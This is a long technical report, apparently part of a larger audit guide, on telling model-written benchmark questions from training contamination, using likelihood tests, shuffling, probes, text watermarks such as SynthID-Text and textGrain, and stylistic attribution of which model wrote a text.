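The likelihood ratio for authorship is the probability of the text if the model wrote it, divided by its probability if a person did. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test catches more model-written texts at the same rate of false alarms than one that compares this ratio to a threshold.

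For training exposure, the proof assumes a model that has memorised its $N$ training texts perfectly. A text that occurs $k$ times among them then has probability $P_M(x) = k/N$. If nobody had deliberately added the text, one would expect $N P_Q(x)$ copies by chance. The evidence that someone did add one works out as the actual number of copies divided by the expected number:

$$\frac{k}{N P_Q(x)} = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

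If we expect 0.5 copies by chance and the model's probability implies 2, the ratio is 4. The ratio is the same whether we are asking who wrote the text or whether the model trained on it.

Real models don't memorise perfectly, and practical methods may not work for both membership inference and AI-text detection, even though the two tasks share an ideal method. Koike and colleagues therefore ranked 15 methods on each task. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.66, and Binoculars, a detector of AI-written text, came first in both. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also treats the tasks as one kind of problem, with token probabilities as the input and only the labels differing.

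The proof compares "the model trained on this" and "the model wrote this" separately with ordinary human text that the model hasn't trained on, but not with each other. In its idealised setting, the model has only memorised its training texts and can write nothing else, so no test could tell the two explanations apart. Real models do write new text, so it should be possible to separate them.

### Ways to separate authorship from exposure

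The auditor can start by checking dates. If the developer finished collecting training data before the contractor began work, the model can't have trained on the contractor's file. A low loss must then have another cause, such as model authorship, plain wording or an older source.

If the dates don't help, the auditor can use a different reference set. Braun argues that a reference set for such a test is valid only if someone who sees just the texts can't tell which set an item came from. Human-written reference questions fail that condition when a chatbot wrote the test. The auditor could have the same chatbot write new questions on the same topics, with similar instructions. If the audited model assigns clearly higher probability to the contractor's questions than to the new ones, authorship alone can't explain the difference, and training exposure becomes a better explanation. She would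 also have to match the contractor's editing, since a person's corrections make text less probable under the model.

She also doesn't know what the contractor typed into the chatbot, and the prompt can greatly affect the result. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used perplexity to tell news summaries written by Ministral-3-8B from human ones. The AUC was 0.997 when the calculation included the prompt and 0.323 when it didn't, so without the prompt the human summaries usually had lower perplexity than the model's own. The paper notes that its texts may have overlapped with the model's training data. That would be the same confusion in reverse, with training exposure hiding authorship. Whatever the reason, high perplexity doesn't show that somebody else wrote a question.

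If the developer will share the order of its training data, there is a more rigorous way to separate text the model wrote from text it was trained on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests of whether a text arose independently of a given model. Models tend to remember what they saw late in training better than what they saw early, so a model's own writing may echo the late documents more. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a person's writing can't be related to that order, even if it was in the training data. A significant relation would therefore suggest that the model wrote the text, not just that it was trained on it. The paper suggests that a reluctant developer could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles. It also lists the resources the tests require as an open problem. An evaluation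 of 500 short questions may contain too little text to show a relation.

### Shuffling the questions

A test that Oren and colleagues proposed in 2023 avoids the problem of style. Braun considers it the most statistically careful of the methods that don't need the training data. The questions in a benchmark file usually have an arbitrary order, so a model should not assign a higher probability to that order unless it trained on the file and learned which question follows which. The auditor measures the probability of the whole file in its published order and in 999 random orders. If the published order is more probable than all 999, the formula for canary strings gives p = 0.001. If 24 of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, p is 0.025.

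Every shuffle contains the same questions, so their style, difficulty and authorship affect all the orders equally. A model that merely wrote the questions, each in a separate conversation, should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to the others.

The reasoning breaks down if the chatbot wrote the questions in one go. The probability of a file is a product in which each question depends on those before it:

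$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

When a chatbot writes 20 questions in one reply, each question depends on the earlier ones. The chatbot may move from acids to solvents, or from easy questions to hard ones, and avoid repeating itself. Both the chatbot and a related model under audit will therefore tend to assign the original order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The auditor could then get p = 0.001 because of how the questions were written, even if neither model had trained on the file. This argument is based on how the models work, and it still needs an experiment in which a model writes a test in sequence and never trains on it.

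The auditor can easily fix this by randomly shuffling the questions before anyone else sees the test and using only that order. A model that hasn't seen the shuffled file then won't systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders, whoever wrote the questions. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the model was trained on the file, not that it wrote the questions.

She can also use the problem to test authorship. If the contractor's drafts preserve the original order and the auditor shared only the shuffled version, the audited model can't have learned the original order from that file. A preference for the original order may mean that a related chatbot wrote the questions in sequence. But people also arrange questions sensibly, so she should check whether an unrelated model prefers that order just as strongly.

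A shuffling test only detects exposure to the file as a whole. Braun notes that it misses questions that reached the training data paraphrased, in another format or one at a time. The auditor also needs the probabilities the model assigns to text she supplies, and the developer may not let her see them.

### When the model gives only answers

One alternative, Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), needs only the model's replies. The tester asks the model the same question many times and measures how much the answers vary, on the theory that a model recites what it has memorised. Sela (2026) tested CDD in *No Memorization, No Detection* by comparing 50 random replies with the model's most likely one. A reply counted as close if no more than 5% of its tokens had to change to match the most likely reply.

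Sela deliberately contaminated small models by fine-tuning them on test items, either adjusting all their weights or using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table shows how often three tests correctly classified grade-school mathematics problems for the largest model (410 million parameters). Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Fine-tuning | Copies of each item | CDD (%) | Perplexity (%) | Min-K% (%) |
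|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 0.19% of weights | 1 | 50 | 58 | 60 |
| LoRA, 0.19% of weights | 10 | 51 | 78 | 77 |
| LoRA, 5.9% of weights | 1 | 50 | 75 | 74 |
| LoRA, 5.9% of weights | 10 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| All weights | 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| All weights | 10 | 96 | 100 | 100 |

CDD worked only once the model had memorised the answers word for word. Across three subjects, it scored above 55% in 7 of 27 conditions, while perplexity did so in 26. CDD's inventors reported good results on models with 7 billion parameters, which memorise more easily, so it may do better on today's systems. Varied answers still don't prove that a model is uncontaminated, nor do uniform answers prove contamination, since a model will keep giving the same short answer to a question that is easy for it.

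### Probes inside the model

An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a probe, a simple classifier, to look in them for signs that the model has seen a question before. Probes are also prone to detecting differences in topic or style between the suspect and reference questions instead. Braun cites one probe that had an AUC of 69.8% when the two sets came from different periods. On deliberately contaminated models, with both sets drawn from the same dataset, its AUC was 54.0% and 51.9%.

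Braun built a test that subtracts the effect of such differences, using a baseline estimated from other texts. One result seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but the baseline was uncertain, and that uncertainty was larger than the random variation Braun had compared the result against. Once the calculation included it, p rose to 0.0745 and the result became inconclusive. The test also found no contamination in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose, so whether models carry a general internal sign of familiarity remains an open question.

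Authorship leaves clearer traces in a model's activations, but they don't transfer well either. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes could use these activations to tell AI-written from human-written texts. But a probe trained on newspaper text got short chats backwards and tended to mark the human ones as AI-written. An auditor would therefore have to train her probe on exam questions similar to those in the test. She can't ask the model instead, because its answers about who wrote a text didn't reflect what the probes could read.

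### Translated test items

Translation can hide exposure from likelihood tests, just as it defeats a word search. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four open models on Arabic versions of MMLU's questions and tested them on the English originals. With all the translated questions in the training data, Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma's from 22.0% to 28.4% and Qwen's from 55.3% to 58.1%. Some of the gain may have come from extra training on multiple-choice questions. Min-K%++, applied to the English text, had an AUC between 0.33 and 0.44 for every model and level of exposure, so it did not detect the contamination.

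Abbas and colleagues propose checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Independent guesses among four options would agree across all three languages 6.25% of the time. Qwen's answers agreed on 9.0% of questions before it trained on half of the translated items and 79.9% afterwards. But Qwen's accuracy improved least, while Mistral's improved most even though its agreement changed only modestly. A model that knows a subject will also answer consistently in three languages, so the researchers present the measure as a diagnostic rather than proof that a model trained on the test.

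## Watermarks in model output

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to its model's output so that anyone with the right key can recognise the text later. A watermark in the contractor's questions would be more direct evidence than low perplexity that the developer's chatbot helped write them. Several large developers began watermarking text in 2026, but they also control the detectors.

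### How SynthID-Text writes and reads a mark

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. A watermark can leave those probabilities unchanged and replace the random number with one that someone with the key can recompute. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude.

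For each new token, the program combines a secret key with the four preceding tokens to produce a seed. It uses the seed to compute several scoring functions, each of which gives every candidate token a 0 or a 1. The scores look like coin flips, but the same key and four tokens always produce the same scores. The program then draws candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. The first function decides the first round, the second function decides the second, and so on. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

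Here is an invented example with two functions and four draws, for a sentence that begins "The first step is to":

| Candidate | Times drawn | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| remove | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| close | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the random pairing puts each "move" against one of the other words. "Remove" and "close" win the first round, and "close" wins the second, although "move" was the most likely word. If the four preceding words were different, the scores would differ, and "move" might win. When each match has two competitors, every word keeps its normal probability on average over the seeds.

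To read the mark, the detector recomputes the scores of each token from the key and the four tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens and $m$ functions,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

where $g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$ is the 0 or 1 that function $\ell$ gives token $x_t$ under seed $r_t$. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher because the tournament favoured high scorers. The detector needs neither the model nor the contractor's prompt, whose absence can ruin a perplexity test.

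The mark is stronger when the model's next word is less predictable. When two different words are matched in the first round, the winner's expected score is 0.75, because it scores 0 only if both words have a 0. When a word is matched against itself, the expected score is 0.5. With two equally likely words, half the matches are between different words, so the average is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the average is only about 0.505. Later rounds add less because the earlier ones have already narrowed the choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 functions.

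### Which models mark their text

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output and make it detectable as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch*, a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

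A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports about 190 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories promise to provide detection, but watermarking is only one of several techniques the code accepts, and the code doesn't specify a shared detector.

| Developer | Text that carries a mark | Main gaps | Who can use the text detector |
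|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 Claude models, worldwide, including through the API | Unlisted models; six older models at non-default settings | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | Unclear for text from the API | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, by default | Other regions; the API, unless the customer turns marking on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

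The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* as it stood in early December 2026. The list runs from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 but omits some models, such as Claude Opus 4, which wrote some of the translation tests described earlier. New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended marking to the listed models Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 16 November, so a contractor who used one of them in October would have received unmarked text.

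OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 but had not released it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. It announced a newer one, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. API developers can turn it on for unspecified "select models", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Questions generated by a contractor outside the EU, or through the API, would therefore usually carry no watermark.

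In *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026), Anthropic promised a detection API "soon". The detector now exists, but Anthropic has not opened it to the public. Eligible users include regulators, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that need to check their own Claude output. The list doesn't mention auditors, so they would have to qualify under another category, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

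Anthropic's and OpenAI's public checkers don't detect model-written text, though an auditor could easily assume they do. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads signed information attached to files. OpenAI's tool covers images and audio, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A clean result from either is no evidence about whether a model wrote the questions in a spreadsheet.

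### What a detected mark means

A detected watermark means the text probably passed through the developer's model, but it doesn't show that the question originated with the model. Anthropic says its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

Translation is the most misleading case for an audit. Suppose a Greek chemist writes questions and an answer key, and the contractor has Claude translate them into English. Claude chooses every English word, so the questions carry a full watermark even though the chemist chose the topics and worked out the answers. The audited model may still benefit from familiar wording, but *Silencer* found that this effect was much smaller than the effect of wrong answers in the key.

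Proofreading leaves a weaker watermark. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the chemist's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports Anthropic's warning that proofread text may still trigger the detector. How often that happens is unknown. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model edited, and none for a detector in commercial use.

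The answer key is harder to trace than the questions. Writing a single letter or number gives the model too few choices to carry a watermark, and the correct result of a calculation gives it none. If the key includes explanations or worked solutions, the auditor should test those too, since they may contain more prose than the questions. A watermark there would suggest that the model helped produce the answers, which matters more for the score than helping to write the questions.

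A watermark identifies which company's model left it, because each company uses its own key. The auditor can therefore use the audited developer's detector to check the questions for that developer's mark, rather than for signs of AI text in general. But a related model from another company might have written them without leaving that mark. And if a contractor generates questions with Gemini and has Claude rewrite them, Claude's mark will largely replace Gemini's.

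### What a missing mark means

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a single item didn't come from the developer's models, even the newest one. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a threshold where 1% of unmarked texts triggered the detector, it caught 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages. Detection was worse on the shorter passages, and a typical exam question has perhaps 40 tokens.

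OpenAI reports higher detection rates for textGrain, about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, also with a 1% target for false positives. OpenAI ran those tests on its own models, so the figures don't show which method is better. Nemecek and colleagues also used only the plain average score, while the public version of SynthID-Text also includes a trained detector.

Watermarks are barely detectable in code. On programming problems, the AUC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, little better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. OpenAI also reports much lower detection for mathematics. A developer may turn the watermark off where the next word is nearly certain, and Nemecek and colleagues note that no company discloses whether it does this or for how much of its output. Watermarks in the laboratory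 questions, which use fixed technical terms, are probably easier to detect than in code but harder than in ordinary prose.

Editing removes a mark faster than the number of changed words suggests. In SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token alters up to five scores. If someone changes 10% of the tokens at random, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, keep their original scores, and if they change 25%, only 24% do. OpenAI's tests of textGrain on 400-token passages show a similar decline. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) gives 62% instead of 66% for the 10% replacement. A contractor who corrects a few obvious mistakes would leave most of the mark in place, but having another model reword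 or translate every question would remove most or all of it.

The choice of watermark matters too, according to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. They compare textGrain with Gumbel-max, an earlier method in which the key and the model's probabilities completely determine the next token. textGrain keeps some extra randomness, which makes replies more varied. In a text of $n$ tokens, let $n^{-p}$ be the share that still carries the mark after editing. Let $n^{-q}$ be the typical probability that the next token isn't the likeliest one. As texts grow longer, detection is possible in the basic setting only if

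$$\text{textGrain: } p + q < \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{Gumbel-max: } 2p + q < 1$$

In 10,000 tokens of predictable text where the most likely token has a probability of about 97.5% (q = 0.4), textGrain requires about 40% of the tokens to keep their mark, and Gumbel-max about 6%. These figures are rough because the theory ignores constant factors. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that textGrain's simple detector, which adds up a score for every token, works in this setting whenever any test could. A better detector could reach the same certainty with less text, but it couldn't detect a mark below the limit.

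### Pooling the evidence from many items

Although one question is too short to judge, a test has hundreds of them, and the auditor can combine their scores. She first converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what she would expect from unmarked text. For SynthID-Text,

$$z = 2\sqrt{mT}\,(\text{score} - 0.5)$$

A 40-token question with 30 functions has 1,200 zeros and ones, so a score of 0.5058 gives z = 0.4. About a third of unmarked questions would score at least that high. But if 100 independent questions average 0.4, the pooled result is

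$$Z = \frac{z_1 + \dots + z_{100}}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.4 \times \sqrt{100} = 4$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.00003, so unmarked questions would produce a result this high about three times in 100,000. The same idea works for textGrain and Gumbel-max. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the Gumbel-max score as a sum in which each unmarked token contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One hundred unmarked questions of 40 tokens each should total about 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 63, so a total of 4,253 also gives Z = 4.

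An average z of 0.4 per question is realistic. If scores follow a normal distribution with the usual spread, the 39% detection rate at 200 tokens implies an average z of about 2. Since z grows with the square root of the length, a 40-token question would average about 0.9, and 100 unedited, marked questions would give a pooled Z of about 9. Pooling also makes a negative result more informative, because unedited prose from a model that marks its text would be unlikely to give a Z near zero. Such a result could still come from an older model, heavy rewording or questions made up mostly of formulas.

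The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, which fails when questions share phrases. If the same five tokens occur in two questions, the fifth gets the same scores both times. Suppose each of the 100 questions contains the same ten tokens from a phrase such as "Which of the following statements best describes", and the same four tokens precede each of them every time. If those ten tokens happen to score high under the key, they do so in all 100 questions. This repetition makes the true standard deviation of the total about five times what the formula assumes. An apparent Z of 4 is really about 0.8, which unmarked text reaches about one time in five.

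The remedy is to count each combination of a token and the four tokens before it only once in the whole test. As a further safeguard, the keyholder can score the same questions with 999 random keys that no model uses. If the questions are unmarked, the real key is no different from the random ones, so the p-value formula for canary strings applies too. A repeated phrase affects the scores under every key, so the comparison remains valid.

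A positive result for a pool of questions doesn't show which ones are watermarked, or how many. In a pool of 100, an average z-score of 0.4 could come from about 44 watermarked questions averaging 0.9 and 56 unmarked ones averaging zero, or from 100 watermarked questions if editing had weakened the watermark. In the first case, flagging every question with a z-score above 1.64 would catch about ten of the 44 watermarked questions, miss the other 34, and wrongly flag about three unmarked ones.

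She can narrow the search by pooling questions separately by writer or delivery, as long as she fixes the groups before seeing any scores. Smaller groups give weaker results, since an average of 0.4 over 25 questions gives a Z of only 2. She also has to allow for the number of groups she tests, because at a 1% threshold, at least one of 20 unmarked groups will exceed it by chance about 18% of the time.

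Pooling evidence across questions also depends on what the detector reports. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark. With such a detector, the auditor could paste all the questions into one document, although the first four tokens of each question would then follow the wrong tokens and add only noise. She could also submit each question separately and count the positives. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of short texts, 100 unwatermarked questions produce five or more positives only about 0.3% of the time.

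### Who controls the key

The audited developer can refuse to run the watermark test. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the developer also calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its results. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) similarly describes keys and detectors as tightly controlled. Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, told New University that people accused because of a detector's result might be unable to replicate it. He thinks courts should demand independent evidence of a detector's accuracy.

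An auditor can collect some of that evidence herself by mixing in questions she knows were written by humans or by chatbots with the test items, as she would for a search of the output log. Watermarking varies by model and region, so her chatbot questions should come from the models and region the contractor could have used.

Publishing the key would remove the need for trust, but *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) argues that it would make the watermark easier to break or forge. Milis and colleagues propose using two keys and publishing only one. Their method, built on a watermark called TextSeal, picks one of the two at random for each token. Anyone can test for the public key, while the developer tests for both. Someone who uses the public detector to remove or forge a watermark changes only the public key's signal, and the developer can detect the imbalance.

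If the developer released the public half as software, an auditor could test her questions on her own computer, without asking the developer's permission or showing it the questions. She would need roughly twice as much text as the developer to reach the same certainty, because she can't read the mark on half the tokens. Where the full detector gives a pooled Z of 4, hers would give about 2.8, for a p-value of 0.002. Milis and colleagues found that public access made forgery possible, but that the private key exposed most of the forgeries. A contractor would have little reason to forge the audited developer's mark, so this risk is probably smaller in audits than in court cases.

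*DHMark* (2026) describes another cryptographic approach, PVMark, in which the developer keeps its key secret but supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical guarantee that it ran the detector correctly. The auditor would no longer have to trust the developer's calculation. She would still need to question the chatbot herself to check that it uses the key in the proof, and the developer could still decline to take part.

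Nemecek and colleagues want accredited auditors to examine how companies manage their keys. They also want a common interface through which anyone could submit a text to every company's detector and receive scores with stated error rates. The interface would help with test items from an unknown source, because one submission could check for several developers' watermarks. As of September 2026, neither the accrediting body nor the interface existed.

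## Recognising a model by its writing style

An auditor without a watermark detector or an output log can still examine the writing. Language models differ in the words, punctuation and sentence patterns they use most often, and researchers use these differences to work out which model wrote a text. They train a classifier on texts of known origin, calculate how probable the text is under each candidate model, or show the text to a strong model and ask which model wrote it.

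### Classifiers trained on known texts

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave 799 prompts to eight models from eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured each reply's length, layout, grammar, word choice and embedding, and trained a simple classifier to name the model. On replies to new prompts, the classifier was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Word choice alone gave 80.1%. The researchers then removed clues and repeated the test:

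| Version of the reply | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4 |
| Without its first and last words | 76.1 |
| Also without layout | 71.9 |
| Also without capitals, punctuation and symbols | 67.0 |
| Paraphrased in full by an LLM | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of all the above | 55.9 |

Opening words are useful clues because chatbots often begin with a stock phrase. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) reports that such phrases appear in a benchmark for AI-text detectors and can make a detector look too accurate. A contractor would delete these phrases before delivering her questions, so 76.1% is a fairer starting point for an audit than 81.4%.

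This classifier can only attribute a text to one of the eight models in its training set, even if a ninth model or a person wrote it. An auditor therefore needs sample texts from every plausible source, including people, and has to keep collecting them as developers release new models.

### Comparing probabilities

The perplexity tests described earlier do not distinguish a model's own writing from any plain, predictable text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) corrects for this by calculating how predictable the text should be if the model wrote it. Suppose a model gives "water" a 90% probability of being the next word and "sand" 10%. Surprise can be measured in bits, with one bit for a word that has a probability of one half. The model's own writing would average 0.47 bits at this point, while the writing of a person who used the two words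 equally often would average 1.74.

The test subtracts the expected surprise, called entropy, from the actual surprise and averages the difference over all $N$ tokens:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[-\log p_A(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}) - H_n\right]$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that model $A$ gives to token $y_n$, and $H_n$ is the entropy of its prediction at that point. If $A$ wrote the text, $D$ should be close to zero. Radvand and colleagues prove that, if the other possible writers differ enough from $A$, both false attributions and misses become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer. If the distance from zero that the test tolerates is halved, the test needs about four times as much text to keep the same guarantee against misses.

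The researchers tried a version of the test on 300-token texts by Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen, comparing each model with the other three. The test wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to the model being tested. It missed at most 4% of a model's own texts in six of eight cases, but 14% of Llama 3's news articles and 10% of its Wikipedia-style passages. The researchers attribute these misses to the similarity between Llama 3 and Llama 2, although the test never missed a text by Llama 2.

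Factual writing is harder to attribute. At a 1% false-alarm rate on human text, the test caught all of Qwen's news articles and stories but only 72% of its Wikipedia-style passages. When the test used only the text's probability, without correcting for entropy, it caught 1% of those passages. Questions about laboratory safety are probably closer to Wikipedia than to fiction.

The experiments were also easier than an audit because the researchers scored each text together with the 30 tokens that prompted it, which an auditor wouldn't have. The entropy correction also doesn't distinguish text a model wrote from text it trained on. A model that has memorised a question predicts each word correctly and with high confidence, so surprise and entropy are both near zero. $D$ is then near zero too, and the test wrongly identifies the model as the question's author.

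The auditor may not be able to get the probabilities either. Radvand and colleagues list OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic, among the companies whose APIs provide them for some models. She could estimate them by asking the model for the next token many times. In most of the settings Radvand and colleagues tested, about 1,000 samples per token nearly matched the exact probabilities. At that rate, a 40-token question would need about 40,000 samples.

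Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Who's Behind the Text?* with ATLAS, a method that needs only sample texts from each family. They give one open model a small add-on for each family and train each add-on to predict that family's writing. For a new text, they compare the predictions token by token and limit how much any one token counts. In a simplified version with two families, a token with 30% probability under the Claude add-on and 10% under the GPT add-on scores 1 for Claude and one third for GPT. GPT's score for a token can't fall below zero, however low the token's probability under the GPT add-on.

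The training texts came from an old version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The researchers then tested ATLAS on text from newer versions and on new kinds of writing (patents and Stack Exchange answers, prompted in a different style). All the texts had 90 to 220 words, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Test texts | Best earlier method (%) | ATLAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
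| Same model versions and kinds of writing as in training | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| New kinds of writing | 95.3 | 98.0 |
| Newer model versions | 72.0 | 84.3 |
| Both | 65.3 | 74.3 |

Accuracy fell more with new model versions than with new subjects. An auditor can reduce this loss by collecting samples from the models available when the contractor was working, rather than relying on a classifier trained a year earlier.

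### Asking a strong model who wrote a text

The simplest approach, which needs no training, is to ask a strong model which model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text*. They collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked five strong models to name the model that wrote each one, without web access or a list of candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Family" means a product line such as Claude Opus.

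| Detector | Company, for texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Company, for texts by the other eight | Company, for all texts | Exact model | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 10.7 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 5.8 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 7.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

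The three strongest detectors almost always recognised text from the three largest companies' models, but they usually named an older model from the same company instead of the correct one. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, and for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) trained a classifier on embeddings of text from 16 open models. It identified the right family (GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama or Qwen) 80.4% of the time and the right model 49.6% of the time. Most errors were between models that differed only in size. Such errors rarely matter in an audit, because a question is developer-derived whichever of the developer's models wrote it.

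But the 80.4% may not carry over to an audit. Kwon and Zou gave the models almost empty prompts that didn't set a subject. More than half of GPT-OSS's texts were about programming or mathematics, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. The classifier could therefore use the subject to help identify the model, which it can't do when a contractor sets the same subject for every model. A classifier trained on these texts might even attribute any multiple-choice question to Qwen.

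Anthropic makes the two best detectors in the study by Desai and colleagues. An auditor testing a Claude model shouldn't rely on them, just as she shouldn't rely on a Claude judge in an embedding search. She could use Gemini 4 Argon instead and lose little accuracy on Claude's texts.

### Why detectors mistake Kimi K3 for Claude

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and at least 89% of those by Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Fable 5.2 correctly identified Moonshot as the source of 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3.

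Desai and colleagues consider these errors consistent with distillation, since a model that trains on Claude's output can pick up its style. Anthropic has publicly accused both Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude. But a detector may name a famous company when it doesn't recognise the writer. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, so their results on K3 alone show little about what changed.

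The detectors' reasons are more informative. For most open models whose texts they attributed to Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinctive habits, which suggests they were guessing a familiar name. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors cited the same dry wit they found in Claude, and Argon also noted Claude's spaced dashes. The detectors found these habits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of the texts showed the same shift, so K3 probably writes more like Claude than its predecessors did.

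It is less certain why Moonshot's model writes like Claude. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of good-quality web text from August 2026, so Moonshot could have trained on some of Claude's writing without deliberately distilling Claude. The two companies may also have trained their models towards similar preferences. Similar style can't establish whether Moonshot distilled Claude deliberately, and tests that compare the models directly are better suited to that question.

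A detector may mistake questions written by Kimi K3 for Claude's. In an audit of Claude, the attribution would be wrong, but the questions may still favour Claude if Kimi learned from it. In an audit of Kimi K3, the same mistake would lead the auditor to accept a test that the audited model wrote.

### From essays to exam questions

Nobody appears to have tested whether these methods can identify which company's model wrote a set of benchmark questions. In the closest studies, people judged whether university exam questions were written by a human or by ChatGPT. In *A ChatGPT-based approach for questions generation in higher education* (2025), lecturers got up to 13.5 out of 15 right. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), students' detection scores averaged 0.62 for their instructor's questions and 0.60 for ChatGPT's, which was not a significant difference. The instructor had used only ChatGPT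 questions that passed two rounds of checks, often after several attempts. A careful contractor would filter out the clumsiest questions in the same way.

Short texts are harder to attribute to a model. When Modarres and colleagues cut their paraphrased and stripped replies to 50 words, accuracy fell to about 22% for the beginning or middle of a reply and 27% for the end. Accuracy would be higher on unedited text, but the nitric acid question has only 30 words. Researchers often exclude such short texts. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) describes a minimum of 350 characters for product reviews, about twice the length of the nitric acid question.

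Accuracy also depends on the task given to the model. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on five kinds of task in a fourth set. It named the right model for 95.3% of arguments and advice, 87.8% of creative texts and 84.7% of explanations, but for only 39.4% of texts that combined supplied sources and 35.9% of rewritten texts. A contractor who has a chatbot write questions about a supplied safety manual, or reword old questions, is setting these last two kinds of task. The published accuracy on essays and stories is therefore probably much higher than a classifier would achieve on test items.

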